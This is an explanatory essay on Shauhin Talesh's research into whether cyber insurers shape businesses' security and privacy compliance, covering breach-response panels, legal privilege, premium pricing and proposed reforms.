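# Shauhin Talesh on cyber insurers as compliance managers

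## What cyber insurance is and why insurers are said to regulate

Cyber insurance covers a business's own costs and its liability to others after a data breach, privacy violation or cyberattack. In a 2018 article, Shauhin Talesh, a professor of law and sociology at the University of California, Irvine, argued that cyber insurers had become "compliance managers" because, as well as paying for losses, they steered how businesses prevent breaches, respond to them and comply with privacy law. After several more years of research, Talesh maintained in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025) that insurers steer businesses, but concluded that this does little for security. He now called insurers "symbolic regulators", because their oversight makes businesses look responsible without making them more secure. Both works draw on an older debate about whether insurance makes people safer or more careless,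 and on a sociological account of how organizations respond to vague laws.

### What the policies cover

A cyber policy usually combines two kinds of cover. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion, restoring data and notifying customers, and income lost while systems are down. Third-party cover pays when others make claims against the policyholder, such as customers whose records leaked or a regulator that opens an investigation. A hospital whose patient files are stolen may need both.

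Older kinds of insurance are poorly suited to these losses. General liability policies mainly cover bodily injury and damage to tangible property, and commercial property policies mainly cover physical loss or damage. A customer database remains intact after a thief copies it. Some cyber losses still fall under policies that weren't written with them in mind, a problem insurers call "silent cyber". The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators, describes a push for clearer exclusions in response. These exclusions give businesses more reason to buy separate cyber policies.

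The cyber insurance market was small when Talesh first wrote about it. He cites a Government Accountability Office figure showing that US premiums grew by half between 2016 and 2019, to $3.1 billion. Hinton (2026) reported in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* that they came to about $9.46 billion in 2025.

Most of that money comes from primary policies, which cover cyber risk alone, and from excess policies, which pay once a primary policy has reached its limit. But nearly 53 percent of policies in force in 2025 were endorsements, which are small additions to other commercial policies, and these brought in 4 percent of the premium, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements*. That is roughly $100 per endorsement. An insurer will not send an engineer to inspect a small business's network for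 a $100 premium, so claims that insurers oversee security must apply mainly to the larger policies.

### Vague law and the demand for guidance

No single federal statute in the United States governs how businesses collect and use personal data. A company may be subject to the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act for medical records, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for financial records and the Federal Trade Commission Act more generally, as well as state laws. Some federal privacy statutes override state law on the same subject, but many do not, so a company can have to follow two slightly different rules for the same data.

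State statutes deal mostly with whom a business must notify after a breach and offer much less guidance on preventing one. Where lawmakers do require prevention, they tend to ask for "reasonable security measures" without defining the phrase. Talesh argues that this vagueness, the technical difficulty of the subject and most businesses' poor preparation created an opportunity for insurers. Companies subject to these laws want to know what counts as reasonable, and insurers sell them policies that come with access to lawyers, security firms and checklists.

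Federal officials encouraged insurers to improve businesses' security. The Department of Homeland Security held working sessions with the industry in 2012 and came away hoping that insurers would offer more coverage to businesses that adopted preventive measures and base premiums on how well a business protected itself. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel created to advise on defending the country against major cyberattacks, again urged the use of insurance to promote security. Meanwhile, neither federal nor state governments were willing to mandate specific practices outside critical sectors such as energy and transportation.

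### Insurance as a form of regulation

The best-known academic case for this hope predates most of the cyber market. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued that private insurers can take over much of the work of setting and enforcing safety standards, and that in some fields they could do it better than government. Once a policyholder has paid the premium, the insurer bears any covered loss, so it saves money by preventing losses. Competition adds to this motive, because an insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, lower its price by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals. Government inspectors have no comparable stake in the result, and courts see only the evidence that the parties bring them.

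Economists had long expected insurance to make people take less care, because someone else will pay if things go wrong. This tendency is called moral hazard. Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that the problem is real but think insurers can reduce it and sometimes solve it, mainly through the prices they charge.

Suppose a distributor faces a 4 percent chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost it $1 million. Round-the-clock monitoring would halve that chance and costs $15,000 a year. Without insurance, the monitoring is worth buying because it cuts the expected yearly loss from $40,000 to $20,000. Now suppose the distributor buys a policy for $48,000 a year that pays everything above the first $100,000 of a loss. Monitoring would then save it only $2,000 a year on average, so it has no financial reason to spend the $15,000, a problem known as moral hazard.

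A large enough discount can restore the incentive. A 20 percent discount saves the distributor $9,600 on its premium, which together with the $2,000 is still $3,400 less than monitoring costs. A 30 percent discount saves it $14,400, which with the $2,000 is $1,400 more than monitoring costs. The insurer also gains at 30 percent, because it gives up $14,400 in premium but monitoring lowers its expected payout by $18,000.

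In the condensed version of their article published by the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue give a real example of a 20 percent discount, which auto insurers often offer drivers who install Lojack, a transmitter for finding stolen cars. They prefer such discounts to a government mandate because each policyholder can compare the discount with its own costs. Those who can take the precaution cheaply will do so, and the rest will pay the higher premium.

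Insurers have other instruments besides price. They can turn an applicant away or make coverage conditional on a precaution. They can exclude a risk, which leaves the policyholder to bear it and worry about it. They can give advice, as pollution insurers do when they send engineers to inspect a landfill. After a loss, they can choose the repairer or the defense lawyer. They can also cancel the policy and refuse to pay if they find that the policyholder gave materially false answers on the application. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff sort these activities into seven categories, which include research and education as well as dealings with public regulators.

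The distributor's insurer could set its discount because the example stipulated that the risk would halve, but real cyber insurers have little loss history to work from, and attackers keep changing their methods. The insurer must also be able to tell whether the monitoring stays on after the discount is granted. Its leverage depends on how badly the customer needs the policy. Most people cannot get a mortgage without home insurance, which gives home insurers influence over who can own a house. Cyber insurers had no such leverage over business in general, since only 45 percent of organizations had any cyber insurance in 2022, according to another Government Accountability Office figure that Talesh cites.

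The evidence from older lines of insurance is mixed. Ben-Shahar and Logue's stronger evidence comes from workers' compensation, where insurers adjust an employer's premium to its accident record. Some studies credit this practice with safer workplaces, especially at larger firms. But Talesh cites Tom Baker and Sean Griffith's research on the insurance that protects corporate directors and officers from shareholder lawsuits. They found that insurers neither monitored the corporations nor made coverage conditional on preventive measures, even though they had a strong financial incentive to discourage misconduct. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether the harm that insurers prevent in a given market outweighs the harm from the extra carelessness that insurance encourages.

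### Soft and hard markets

Whether insurers act as regulators may depend on the year. In a soft market they compete for buyers with low prices and easy terms, while in a hard market they raise prices, tighten terms, and can be more selective about whom they insure.

Suppose a rival insurer asks the distributor no questions about monitoring and quotes $42,000. Counting its expected share of any loss, the distributor would pay $46,000 a year with the rival and no monitoring, and $50,600 with the first insurer and the monitoring that earns its 30 percent discount, so it switches and drops the monitoring. The first insurer could win it back with any price below $29,000, and would still expect to pay out only $18,000 a year on a customer with monitoring. On these numbers, Ben-Shahar and Logue are right about competition. But the insurer will cut its price that far only if it trusts its estimate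 of what monitoring achieves. Otherwise, it is easier to match the rival and stop asking questions. Talesh lists competition for market share in a soft market among the main reasons cyber insurers failed to improve security.

During the hard market of 2020 to 2022, when ransomware losses surged, US cyber insurance premiums more than doubled, from $4.07 billion to $9.69 billion, according to the NAIC. Prices then began to fall, and in 2024 total premium fell for the first time. US cyber rates dropped for the eighth quarter in a row in the first quarter of 2026, Hinton reported, even though the loss ratio (losses as a percentage of premium) had risen from 48.7 in 2024 to 53 in 2025. The rating agency AM Best, quoted in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), expects insurers to struggle to bring that ratio down while prices keep falling.

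Talesh acknowledges that he did most of his research between 2015 and 2021 and therefore saw mainly the soft market that came before prices rose. Insurers said publicly that they demanded stronger security from clients once the market hardened, but he treats whether they did as an open empirical question.

### Two ideas from sociology

Most writing on insurance as regulation comes from law and economics, in which the law is a fixed set of rules and insurers and policyholders calculate how to respond. Talesh, who was trained in a different tradition, studies how organizations decide what a law requires of them, and he combines two existing ideas to explain it.

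In their edited volume *Embracing Risk* (2002), Tom Baker and Jonathan Simon developed the idea of "governing through risk", in which institutions steer conduct by calculating and managing risk, where a state might command or punish. Before he studied cyber insurance, Talesh found a clear case in employment practices liability insurance, which covers employers when workers accuse them of discrimination. The insurers who sell it also offer training and model workplace policies. Talesh observed that in their materials and at their conferences, these insurers presented discrimination law chiefly as a source of lawsuits. Their advice dealt more with avoiding claims and making them easier to defend against than with preventing discrimination.

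This complicates the economic theory. In Ben-Shahar and Logue's account, an insurer profits when it pays out less, but it saves money whether an employer stops discriminating or just becomes harder to sue. Similarly, an insurer can lower its costs from a data breach by preventing the breach or by handling it so well afterwards that nobody sues.

The other idea is legal endogeneity, which the sociologist Lauren Edelman set out most fully in *Working Law* (2016). Edelman argued that when a law is vague, the organizations it was supposed to control end up supplying much of its meaning. That makes its meaning endogenous, whereas we usually think of law as exogenous, with legislatures and courts making it and organizations obeying or breaking it.

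Edelman's main case was employment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but did not define it. Employers could not be sure what would count as compliance, so they created policies, offices and procedures that looked like compliance. Talesh recounts that only 30 of the 346 organizations in Edelman's sample had written antidiscrimination guidelines by 1969. Another 118 adopted them in the 1970s and 75 more in the 1980s, for a total of nearly two-thirds. Civil rights offices and complaint procedures also spread.

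Managers ran these offices and procedures and brought a manager's concerns to them. They might, for instance, treat a complaint of sexual harassment as a clash of personalities to smooth over. Some of the new structures may have helped employees, but an employer could have all of them in place and change very little. Over time everyone involved, including judges, came to regard them as what a law-abiding employer does. Courts increasingly accepted the existence of a policy or grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, without examining whether it worked, so employers had in effect helped to shape the law against discrimination.

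Talesh found that legislators did something similar with consumer law. Car manufacturers facing strong warranty statutes set up their own forums for resolving disputes, where buyers had fewer rights than in court. Lawmakers later wrote those forums into the statutes and required buyers to use them.

The employers Edelman studied worked out the meaning of Title VII largely through their own managers and personnel departments. In Talesh's account of cyber insurance, a business facing a vague duty of "reasonable" security often turns instead to its insurer, whose staff and hired experts think in terms of risk and may supply the policies and procedures it adopts. He also suggests that legislators, regulators and rating agencies, as well as judges, might come to treat an insurer's recommendations as the standard for good security.

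## The 2018 claim that insurers manage compliance

Talesh first set out his thesis in *Data Breach, Privacy, and Cyber Insurance*, which the journal *Law & Social Inquiry* published online in 2017 and in print in 2018. His term "compliance manager" can mean three things. The first is that insurers offer services for preventing, detecting and responding to breaches and for complying with privacy law. The second is that policyholders use these services and act differently as a result. The third and strongest is that the services work, so that businesses suffer fewer or less harmful breaches, or obey the law better. Talesh documented that insurers offer the services, inferred that policyholders use them, and acknowledged that he had no data on whether they work.

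### One breach from start to finish

A company that runs dental clinics in three states might hold records on 60,000 patients and have two IT employees, no lawyer and no press office. When it buys a cyber policy, the insurer offers it a review of its security practices, called a health check, and a remote check of its internet-facing systems, called an external scan. A larger company's own security team would do this work.

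Some months later a receptionist types her password into a fake login page, and an intruder gets into her mailbox. The office manager calls the insurer's hotline number listed on the policy. Woods and Böhme (2021) found in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* that an outside law firm usually answers these calls in the United States. A lawyer from that firm becomes the breach coach and does the job of a legal department, including working out which laws apply and choosing the other specialists.

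Next, the forensic investigators do what a security department would do: they shut the intruder out and establish which emails the intruder could read. The clinics then have to notify their patients. States differ on what counts as personal information, how quickly a company must notify people and whether it must also tell the attorney general, so the letters may need to differ slightly from state to state. The breach coach settles the wording, and a mailing firm sends the letters and takes the calls that follow, work that would otherwise fall to compliance and customer service staff. If reporters take an interest, a public relations firm does the job of the press office the clinics lack. A credit monitoring company watches the patients' credit files for signs of fraud, so the clinics don't have to arrange other help for angry patients.

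The insurer pays for most of this and has approved most of the people doing it. The clinics' managers have mostly agreed to decisions that others made.

### What Talesh observed

Talesh attended four industry conferences over two years and observed about 31 sessions. Speakers mentioned the services in 22 of them. He also conducted 22 informal interviews of 5 to 30 minutes each, or at most 11 hours in total, and reviewed more than 30 of the services, along with insurance policies and webinars.

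This is good evidence of what insurers offered. If speakers bring up the services in most sessions, and the same services appear in policies and webinars, insurers clearly regard them as part of the product. But it is much weaker evidence of what policyholders did with them, because insurers and their vendors go to conferences partly to find customers, and a company that never used its free security training is unlikely to speak about it there. Sales material is weak evidence for the same reason. In its policyholder brochure *Incident Response Panel* (2025), Cowbell calls a cyber incident "stressful and full of unknowns; unless you are a Cowbell policyholder."

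Talesh tried to close this gap in his ninth footnote by treating growing purchases of cyber insurance as a sign that buyers found the services useful. But insurers sell the services and the coverage together. The dental company may have bought its policy because a large client insisted on it, or because it feared a lawsuit, and its premium would count toward the growth even if nobody there looked at the scan. Talesh's own later interviews undercut the inference, because policyholders regularly used the post-breach services but seldom used the pre-breach ones, although both came with the same policy.

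### The argument and two other kinds of insurance

The argument of the 2018 article has four premises:

1. Privacy law is fragmented and vague, and most businesses are badly prepared for a breach.
2. Along with their policies, insurers sell services for prevention, detection, response and legal compliance.
3. Businesses rely on these services for work that their own departments would otherwise do, or that nobody would do.
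4. Whoever does that work decides much of what compliance means in practice.

Talesh cites surveys from 2015 and 2016 to support the claim about preparation. Most organizations in them did not think they were ready for a breach. His fieldwork supports the claim about what insurers sell. The claim about reliance is an inference, and the last premise comes from Edelman's work on how employers gave meaning to discrimination law. None of the four premises requires the services to work, because an insurer could still be managing a company's compliance even if it did so badly.

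Talesh contrasted cyber insurers, which offered help at every stage, with the hands-off directors' and officers' insurers that Baker and Griffith had studied. The two findings rest on different kinds of evidence. Baker and Griffith interviewed people in the business about what insurers did, while Talesh mostly heard insurers describe what they offered. The contrast holds for what insurers offered, but it doesn't establish that cyber insurers had more influence on what their customers did.

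Employment practices insurers, which offered training and model policies, were a closer match to cyber insurers. But they concentrated on avoiding claims, whereas Talesh described the cyber insurers' work as "less about simply avoiding being sued" and more about preventing incidents. An employment practices insurer pays when a worker brings a claim, but a cyber insurer has a financial reason to prevent the incident itself, because it also pays for investigations, lost income and notification letters when nobody sues. Woods and Böhme accept that the comparison may hold, but they warn against underestimating how much legal risk shapes prevention and sometimes hinders it.

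Talesh thought insurers' involvement could be a net benefit if their services worked as claimed, because most businesses were so poorly prepared, but that it was too early to say whether they did. He also worried that businesses would hand off their responsibility for security. The dental company, for example, might decide that it doesn't need its own response plan because it has a hotline number on file.

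### How insurer panels work

Later research supports Talesh most strongly on what happens after a breach. Woods and Böhme, who study the economics of computer security, collected the panels of 24 insurers, which contained 480 listings for 151 firms. They also interviewed 29 people, mostly investigators, insurance staff and lawyers. From this evidence they drew up 12 general statements about the market, presented them in an online workshop and asked the audience to contradict them. The audience rejected one, that clients often replace technical firms halfway through an investigation. This was a weak test, since only 17 of the 61 viewers wrote anything in the chat and the researchers could not check who they were.

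Joining a panel can be slow. One firm exchanged documents with an insurer for more than a year before giving up. Firms that want a place agree their prices in advance, typically about 30 percent below the market rate, and in return can expect regular work. After a breach, the hotline operator recommends firms from the panel, and most policyholders accept the recommendation. Insurers rarely supervise an individual investigation closely. They discipline firms mainly by withholding future cases from those that perform badly or submit disputed bills.

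Insurers make services available and also influence whom the policyholder hires, at what price and for how much work. The compliance manager thesis holds up well on this point.

Policyholders give up some freedom of choice in return. They can ask the insurer to approve a firm of their own when they buy the policy, but insurers often won't pay for an outside firm hired without approval. Even with approval, policyholders may have to cover the difference in price. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, spoke to some lawyers who charged $500 an hour, with associates as low as $300, and to others at elite firms who charged about $1,500. If an insurer pays only $500 an hour, a policyholder who hires an elite lawyer for 100 hours at $1,500 must pay the remaining $100,000.

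Policyholders also don't necessarily get the famous firm listed on the panel. Some of Woods and Böhme's interviewees called this a "bait-and-switch", because most policyholders end up with a cheaper and less reputable investigator. A more innocent explanation is that the famous firms have limited capacity and avoid routine cases. Routine cases, such as a compromised mailbox at a dental clinic, also don't need the people who investigate foreign intelligence services.

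A policyholder can also have good reason to accept the cheaper firm. Suppose that firm takes two days longer than the famous one, each lost day costs the dental company $8,000 that the policy doesn't cover, and hiring the famous firm would take $40,000 of the company's own money. The company will accept the recommendation, because it loses only $16,000 by doing so. A hospital that loses $100,000 a day would hire the famous firm instead, because the delay would cost it $200,000. Arce, Woods and Böhme (2024), in *Economics of incident response panels in cyber insurance*, modeled this kind of choice mathematically and worked out when policyholders will accept the hotline's recommendation. They also showed that a panel with firms of differing efficiency can reduce adverse selection, which arises here because policyholders know more than the insurer about how large their losses are likely to be.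 The model explains why the arrangement might survive, but it contains no data on which firms hotlines assign or how well those firms perform.

Whether panels make the work better or worse is harder to settle. Woods and Böhme use an example to explain the fear that insurers are driving quality out of the market. Suppose a thorough investigation costs $500 an hour, a shallow one costs $250, and the insurer can't tell them apart. An investigator hired only once would do the shallow work at any agreed price and keep the difference, so the insurer might as well pay $250. But panel firms expect to be hired again soon, which gives them a reason to do good work. The insurer can also negotiate before an attack, whereas a company in the middle of one can't shop around.

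The insurer's weakness is that it judges quality largely through the breach coach, who may care more about how promptly investigators return calls than about what they find. Still, a company with no response plan probably benefits. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Lessons Lost* that cyber insurance had improved planning for breaches, especially for firms with few resources. An industry estimate suggests a far larger gain. A speaker quoted in Insurance Times put average downtime after a ransomware attack at two to three days with specialist help and two to three months without it. We can't credit the specialists with much of that difference unless the two groups of businesses were otherwise alike, and businesses that buy insurance may well have had better backups to begin with.

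Panels also concentrate the work in a few firms. Woods and colleagues found that four law firms, 6 percent of the total, held 38 percent of the law firm relationships. One of them, Mullen Coughlin, opened in 2016 and was on 19 of the 24 panels by 2020. Some lawyers and investigators call firms "breach mills" when they handle thousands of incidents a year at low rates, give much of the work to junior lawyers and follow the same protocol each time.

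This concentration is some of the best support for Talesh's sociological argument. To notify the right patients, the dental company has to know which emails in the receptionist's mailbox contain personal data. Having a team of paralegals read them all can cost up to $500,000, according to Woods and Böhme, so firms often use software to sort the emails. The software will miss some, and some patients entitled to a letter will never receive one. Breach coaches and their vendors in effect decide how many missed emails are acceptable. Because so few firms handle so many cases, their habits become the industry's norm, much as employers' grievance procedures became the norm under Title VII.

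Post-breach services can also affect prevention. Investigators often install monitoring tools while they work, and three of Woods and Böhme's interviewees said that at least half of clients keep paying for the tools afterwards, a cost the policy doesn't cover. In these cases, security changes because an investigator sold the client a tool, which is different from an insurer managing risk.

### Why lawyers keep findings off paper

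The main advantage of having lawyers direct what is largely technical work is confidentiality. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for expected litigation. If a lawyer hires the investigators, the client can argue that these rules allow it to withhold the findings from people suing over the breach.

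Capital One tried this after a thief took data on 100 million of its customers in 2019. Its law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant, which wrote a full report on what had gone wrong. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it. The court found that Capital One had not shown that the report would have looked much different without a lawsuit. The bank had Mandiant on retainer before the breach and passed the report to technical and management staff.

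Schwarcz and colleagues found that many lawyers responded by avoiding written reports. All 23 lawyers they interviewed said they did not always encourage one, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to do this. One lawyer estimated that 75 percent of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75 percent now did not.

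Recommendations worry lawyers most. If investigators list nine improvements and the client makes three, the list becomes evidence of negligence if an attacker later exploits one of the other six. Lawyers therefore often prefer to pass on advice by phone. Many think the client loses little this way, and some dismiss investigators' recommendations as boilerplate or a pitch for more work. Investigators mostly disagree. One pointed out that he could not read 7,000 IP addresses aloud to a client that needed to block them, and that the employee who hears the advice today may have left by the time anyone acts on it. Others said that a written report helps IT staff get security funding from management.

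The insurer also rarely sees the findings in writing, even though it pays for the investigation. Woods and colleagues found that one of the largest US cyber insurers received a forensic report in fewer than 5 percent of claims. Most insurers accept this because they would also have to pay if a disclosed report helped a lawsuit succeed, and some feared they would lose customers if they demanded reports. When Schwarcz and colleagues wrote, no court had squarely decided whether sharing a report with a cyber insurer waives the privilege.

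They doubt that the benefits of secrecy justify its drawbacks. Few incidents lead to lawsuits, fewer still get far enough for the other side to demand documents, and judges often reject claims of privilege. They suggest that breach lawyers may stress privilege partly because it keeps them in charge. Courts have not become more willing to accept these claims since Capital One. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarizes advice from two lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, who cite further rulings up to 2023 and tell clients to assume that privilege will not cover communications with a forensic firm.

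These findings are not fully independent. Both 2023 articles draw on the same 69 interviews, which include the 29 from Woods and Böhme's earlier study. Interviews also can't establish exactly how common a practice is. Woods, an author of all the panel and privilege studies discussed here, is also principal security researcher at the insurer Coalition, according to Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on the attorney-client privilege tactic shaping every IR investigation*. But the lawyers described their own habits, including some unflattering ones, and investigators and insurers gave much the same account.

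If that account is right, cyber insurance after a breach looks more like employment practices insurance than Talesh allowed in 2018, because fear of lawsuits drives much of the response. Insurers can still manage how a policyholder meets its notification duties, since the breach coach handles those directly. They are much less able to manage prevention when they don't know which failures let the attackers in. By 2022 a few insurers had begun to resist. One had drafted policy wording that would require policyholders to hand over every report their vendors wrote, and another was considering leaving lawyers out of the initial response.

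## Whether insurers make policyholders more secure

An insurer can try to improve a policyholder's security by requiring particular measures or by charging less to businesses that have them. Neither approach is much use unless it reduces losses. Researchers have decent evidence on insurers' requirements and prices up to about 2020, but much less on losses.

### What insurers demand

Few researchers have responded to Talesh directly, and most of the disagreement is about the wider idea that insurance can regulate. The main direct response came from Woods and Moore, who objected in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* (2020) that his 2018 article relied on insurers' self-reports. They interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and compared their answers with several earlier studies.

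One of those studies, *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examined policies, application forms and price schedules from 235 filings that insurers had made with US state regulators. The 44 application forms asked about security but collected only "very rudimentary information" about an applicant's technical systems. Larger clients often skip the form, and their brokers arrange a meeting or call instead. Underwriters told Woods and Moore that some of their questions went unanswered, and one said that a client could buy a policy without naming the suppliers it depended on.

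Insurers demanded even less once they had sold the policy. Woods and Moore describe one well-known exception, in which Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health System because Cottage had left factory settings in place and run software too old to patch, after stating otherwise on its application. People in the market widely thought that Cottage should have negotiated a contract without the terms that allowed this. Brokers have a reason to get such terms removed, since they usually earn a percentage of the premium and gain more from broad cover than from a cheaper policy with conditions. Buyers do too, because any large network will have a late patch somewhere, and a policy that lapses whenever a patch is late is worth very little.

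### What prices reward

In 2001 the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that insurers would give discounts to companies that replaced insecure software with something safer. Romanosky and colleagues found that 45 percent of the pricing formulas in their sample did not account for security. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many used a flat rate based on expected loss, while the more sophisticated ones used answers from the security questionnaire.

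The 45 percent figure is a share of pricing formulas, not of premium, and it covers only policies whose prices insurers had to file. A broker told Talesh that most cyber policies are not subject to that requirement, which leaves underwriters freer to reward good security. The London underwriters have that freedom but did not seem to use it much. They based discounts on their overall impression of a client and could not quantify the discount for any single measure. "It is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs," one said.

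Even a generous discount may be too small to matter. Cyber premiums typically run from 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the policy limit, according to Trout, so a policy with a $5 million limit would cost between $2,500 and $25,000 a year. A 30 percent discount on the higher figure saves $7,500, half the price of the $15,000 monitoring service in the earlier example. A discount could persuade the distributor in that example only because its premium was $48,000.

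Most discounts also go to companies that already have the security measures being rewarded. Woods and Moore compare this to a cinema's student discount, which nobody expects to persuade people to go to university.

Premiums do not seem to have become much better matched to companies' security since. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that most insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A company that pays the same premium whatever it spends on security will reasonably conclude that its insurer doesn't much care how secure it is.

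### The hard market as a challenge to Talesh

Talesh mostly observed a soft market, in which insurers compete for customers, and he partly blames that competition for their failure to improve security. If insurers became strict once customers had no alternatives, he may have described a phase that was about to end.

Woods argues roughly this in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*. For two decades, applicants and brokers sought the underwriters with the lowest prices and standards, so insurers that understood security could not use their knowledge. Ransomware losses changed this and made room for insurers that could price risk accurately and push customers to improve. Woods's employer, Coalition, would benefit if he is right. But underwriters he and Moore interviewed earlier were already hoping for a harder market, so that they could "start asking tougher questions and start demanding things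 of the client."

The best candidate for a real change is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, in addition to a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making it standard in the 2010s, but that timing is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Talesh notes that in January 2021 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was still finding that victims of attacks on cloud services had not enforced it. Woods and Moore also found few security obligations in contracts at the end of the 2010s. If insurers did spread it, it was probably mostly during the hard market.

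Even Schwarcz and Wolff, who are skeptical of insurers, accept that insurers now sometimes require better security. Talesh reports that some insurers saw new customers arrive with better defenses. But the ransomware attacks frightened businesses as well as insurers, and many businesses would have tightened their security anyway. To separate the insurers' effect from that of the attacks, researchers would have to compare similar businesses with and without insurance over the same years.

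Some of these requirements seem to have outlasted the high prices. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), which appeared after prices had been falling for some time, reports that many insurers still ask for encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication. It also reports that insurers have not started checking much more closely, and that many keep to questionnaires because brokers and clients dislike anything more intrusive. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to switch it on for a few old accounts, and those accounts may be enough to let an attacker in.

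Loss ratios cannot show whether security improved. Suppose an insurer pays $70 million in claims on $100 million of premium, then doubles its prices and keeps the same customers. If attackers do as much damage the next year, its loss ratio falls from 70 to 35 percent even though no one prevented a breach. Lower prices raise the ratio in the same way. With no change in claims, an 8 percent fall in prices would account for the US ratio's recent rise from 48.7 to 53 percent.

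Insurance may also encourage attackers, because a criminal who expects an insurer to pay has more reason to demand a ransom. Losses could then rise even while policyholders' defenses improve. Trout cites kidnap insurers, who have worked hard to avoid encouraging kidnapping. Scholars attribute their success partly to the small number of insurers in that market, and cyber insurance has many more. Tom Baker and Anja Shortland studied kidnapping and ransomware in 2022, although Talesh notes that they did not closely examine how cyber insurers manage policyholders' risk.

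### Integrated insurers

Talesh himself found a counterexample to his conclusion that insurers do little for security: a few young companies, including Coalition and At-Bay, build security monitoring into their policies. These integrated insurers sell mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. Much of his account of how they work comes from one interview with an At-Bay expert.

At-Bay runs an external scan before it offers a quote and repeats it about once a month during the policy. If the scan finds a serious weakness, its security staff contact the customer and help fix it. Applicants who add a recommended tool, such as a filter for incoming email, can get broader cover. At-Bay also requires some fixes, and will not insure a company that has left open a remote desktop port, which lets staff or intruders control an office computer from elsewhere. The expert said that other insurers traced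 about a quarter of their losses to these ports in 2018 and 2019, while At-Bay traced none, and that At-Bay's customers made claims less than half as often as the industry average.

An insurer such as At-Bay could reach that figure without making anyone safer. Suppose 1,000 businesses want insurance. 800 have closed their ports and have a 2 percent chance of a claim each year, while 200 have open ports and a 14 percent chance. Together they would make 44 claims a year, a rate of 4.4 percent. An insurer that turns away the 200 will have a claim rate of 2 percent, less than half the average. If the 200 then buy policies elsewhere and change nothing, there will still be 44 claims. If they close their ports to qualify, and their risk falls to 2 percent, there will be only 20 claims. The insurer's own claim rate would be 2 percent in both cases.

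Differences in policyholder size could also distort the comparison. If small businesses make fewer claims than large ones, an insurer that sells mainly to small businesses will have a claim rate below the industry average even if it does nothing to make them more secure.

The expert's account of the pandemic is better evidence. When employees began working from home, At-Bay scanned its existing customers and found that a number had opened remote desktop ports. About half closed them within 24 hours of a warning, and perhaps another 20 percent did so within two weeks. A few refused or didn't answer the phone, and At-Bay did not cancel their policies. All these customers had already passed the entry check, so selection at that stage cannot explain why most of them closed their ports. Some might have done so without a warning. At-Bay could estimate how many by scanning companies it doesn't insure,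 because open ports are visible from outside.

Researchers have separated these effects in auto insurance. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, whose work Trout cites, found that safer drivers were more likely to let an insurer monitor them, and that they then became 30 percent safer. Both effects may be present among At-Bay's customers, but we can't tell from its figures how much each contributes.

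At-Bay's example also complicates Talesh's view that competition in a soft market kept insurers from improving security, because At-Bay was requiring closed ports in 2018 and 2019, in the middle of that market. An insurer could therefore be strict while competing for customers, though this may have been harder for insurers without At-Bay's automated checks and security staff.

### Talesh's reforms and the federal backstop

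Talesh makes four recommendations to insurers:

1. Keep assessing policyholders throughout the policy, as well as when they apply.
2. Tie premiums to reliable evidence of good security.
3. Require applicants to fix serious weaknesses before they get cover.
4. Help policyholders reduce their risk as threats change.

At-Bay already does most of this, although Talesh does not endorse any company or promise that the model will work. Getting other insurers to follow is difficult. An insurer that becomes strict alone may lose customers to a rival with a shorter form, and Woods and Moore point out that insurers would probably break competition law if they agreed to become strict together. Payment card companies could impose a common security standard because they can threaten to cut a merchant off from card payments. Even so, after nearly every large theft of card data, investigators found that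 the merchant had not been following the standard.

A government could give all insurers the same reason to be strict about policyholders' security. In "Uncle Sam RE", Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, his co-author on some of his later research, proposed a federal backstop that would cover part of insurers' losses after a catastrophic cyberattack. It would apply once losses under cyber policies exceeded, or seemed likely to exceed, $10 billion, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Joining would be voluntary, but insurers that joined would have to make policyholders meet a minimum standard of security and report incidents promptly. Insurers would also have to accept the government's finding on who was behind an attack and give up the right to refuse payment by calling it an act of war.

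The plan gets around the competition problem only if insurers value the protection enough to risk annoying their customers. According to figures Trout collects, NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, cost insurers about $3 billion, and the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost them at most $1.5 billion. Neither would have come close to the threshold. Coalition estimated in 2023 that a much worse event, one expected once in 250 years, would cost insurers $30 billion in the United States. But an insurer that has already excluded or capped its largest risks may not give up much for help it expects never to need. The British government declined to set up a backstop of its own, partly because it worried about harming competition.

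### What the record means for insuring AI developers

Some supporters of AI liability hope that if developers have to pay for the harm their systems cause, insurers will push them to be careful. Schwarcz and Wolff think the history of cyber insurance is strong evidence against this. They expect AI insurers to base premiums on a company's size and industry, and to do more to help it avoid lawsuits than to help it avoid accidents.

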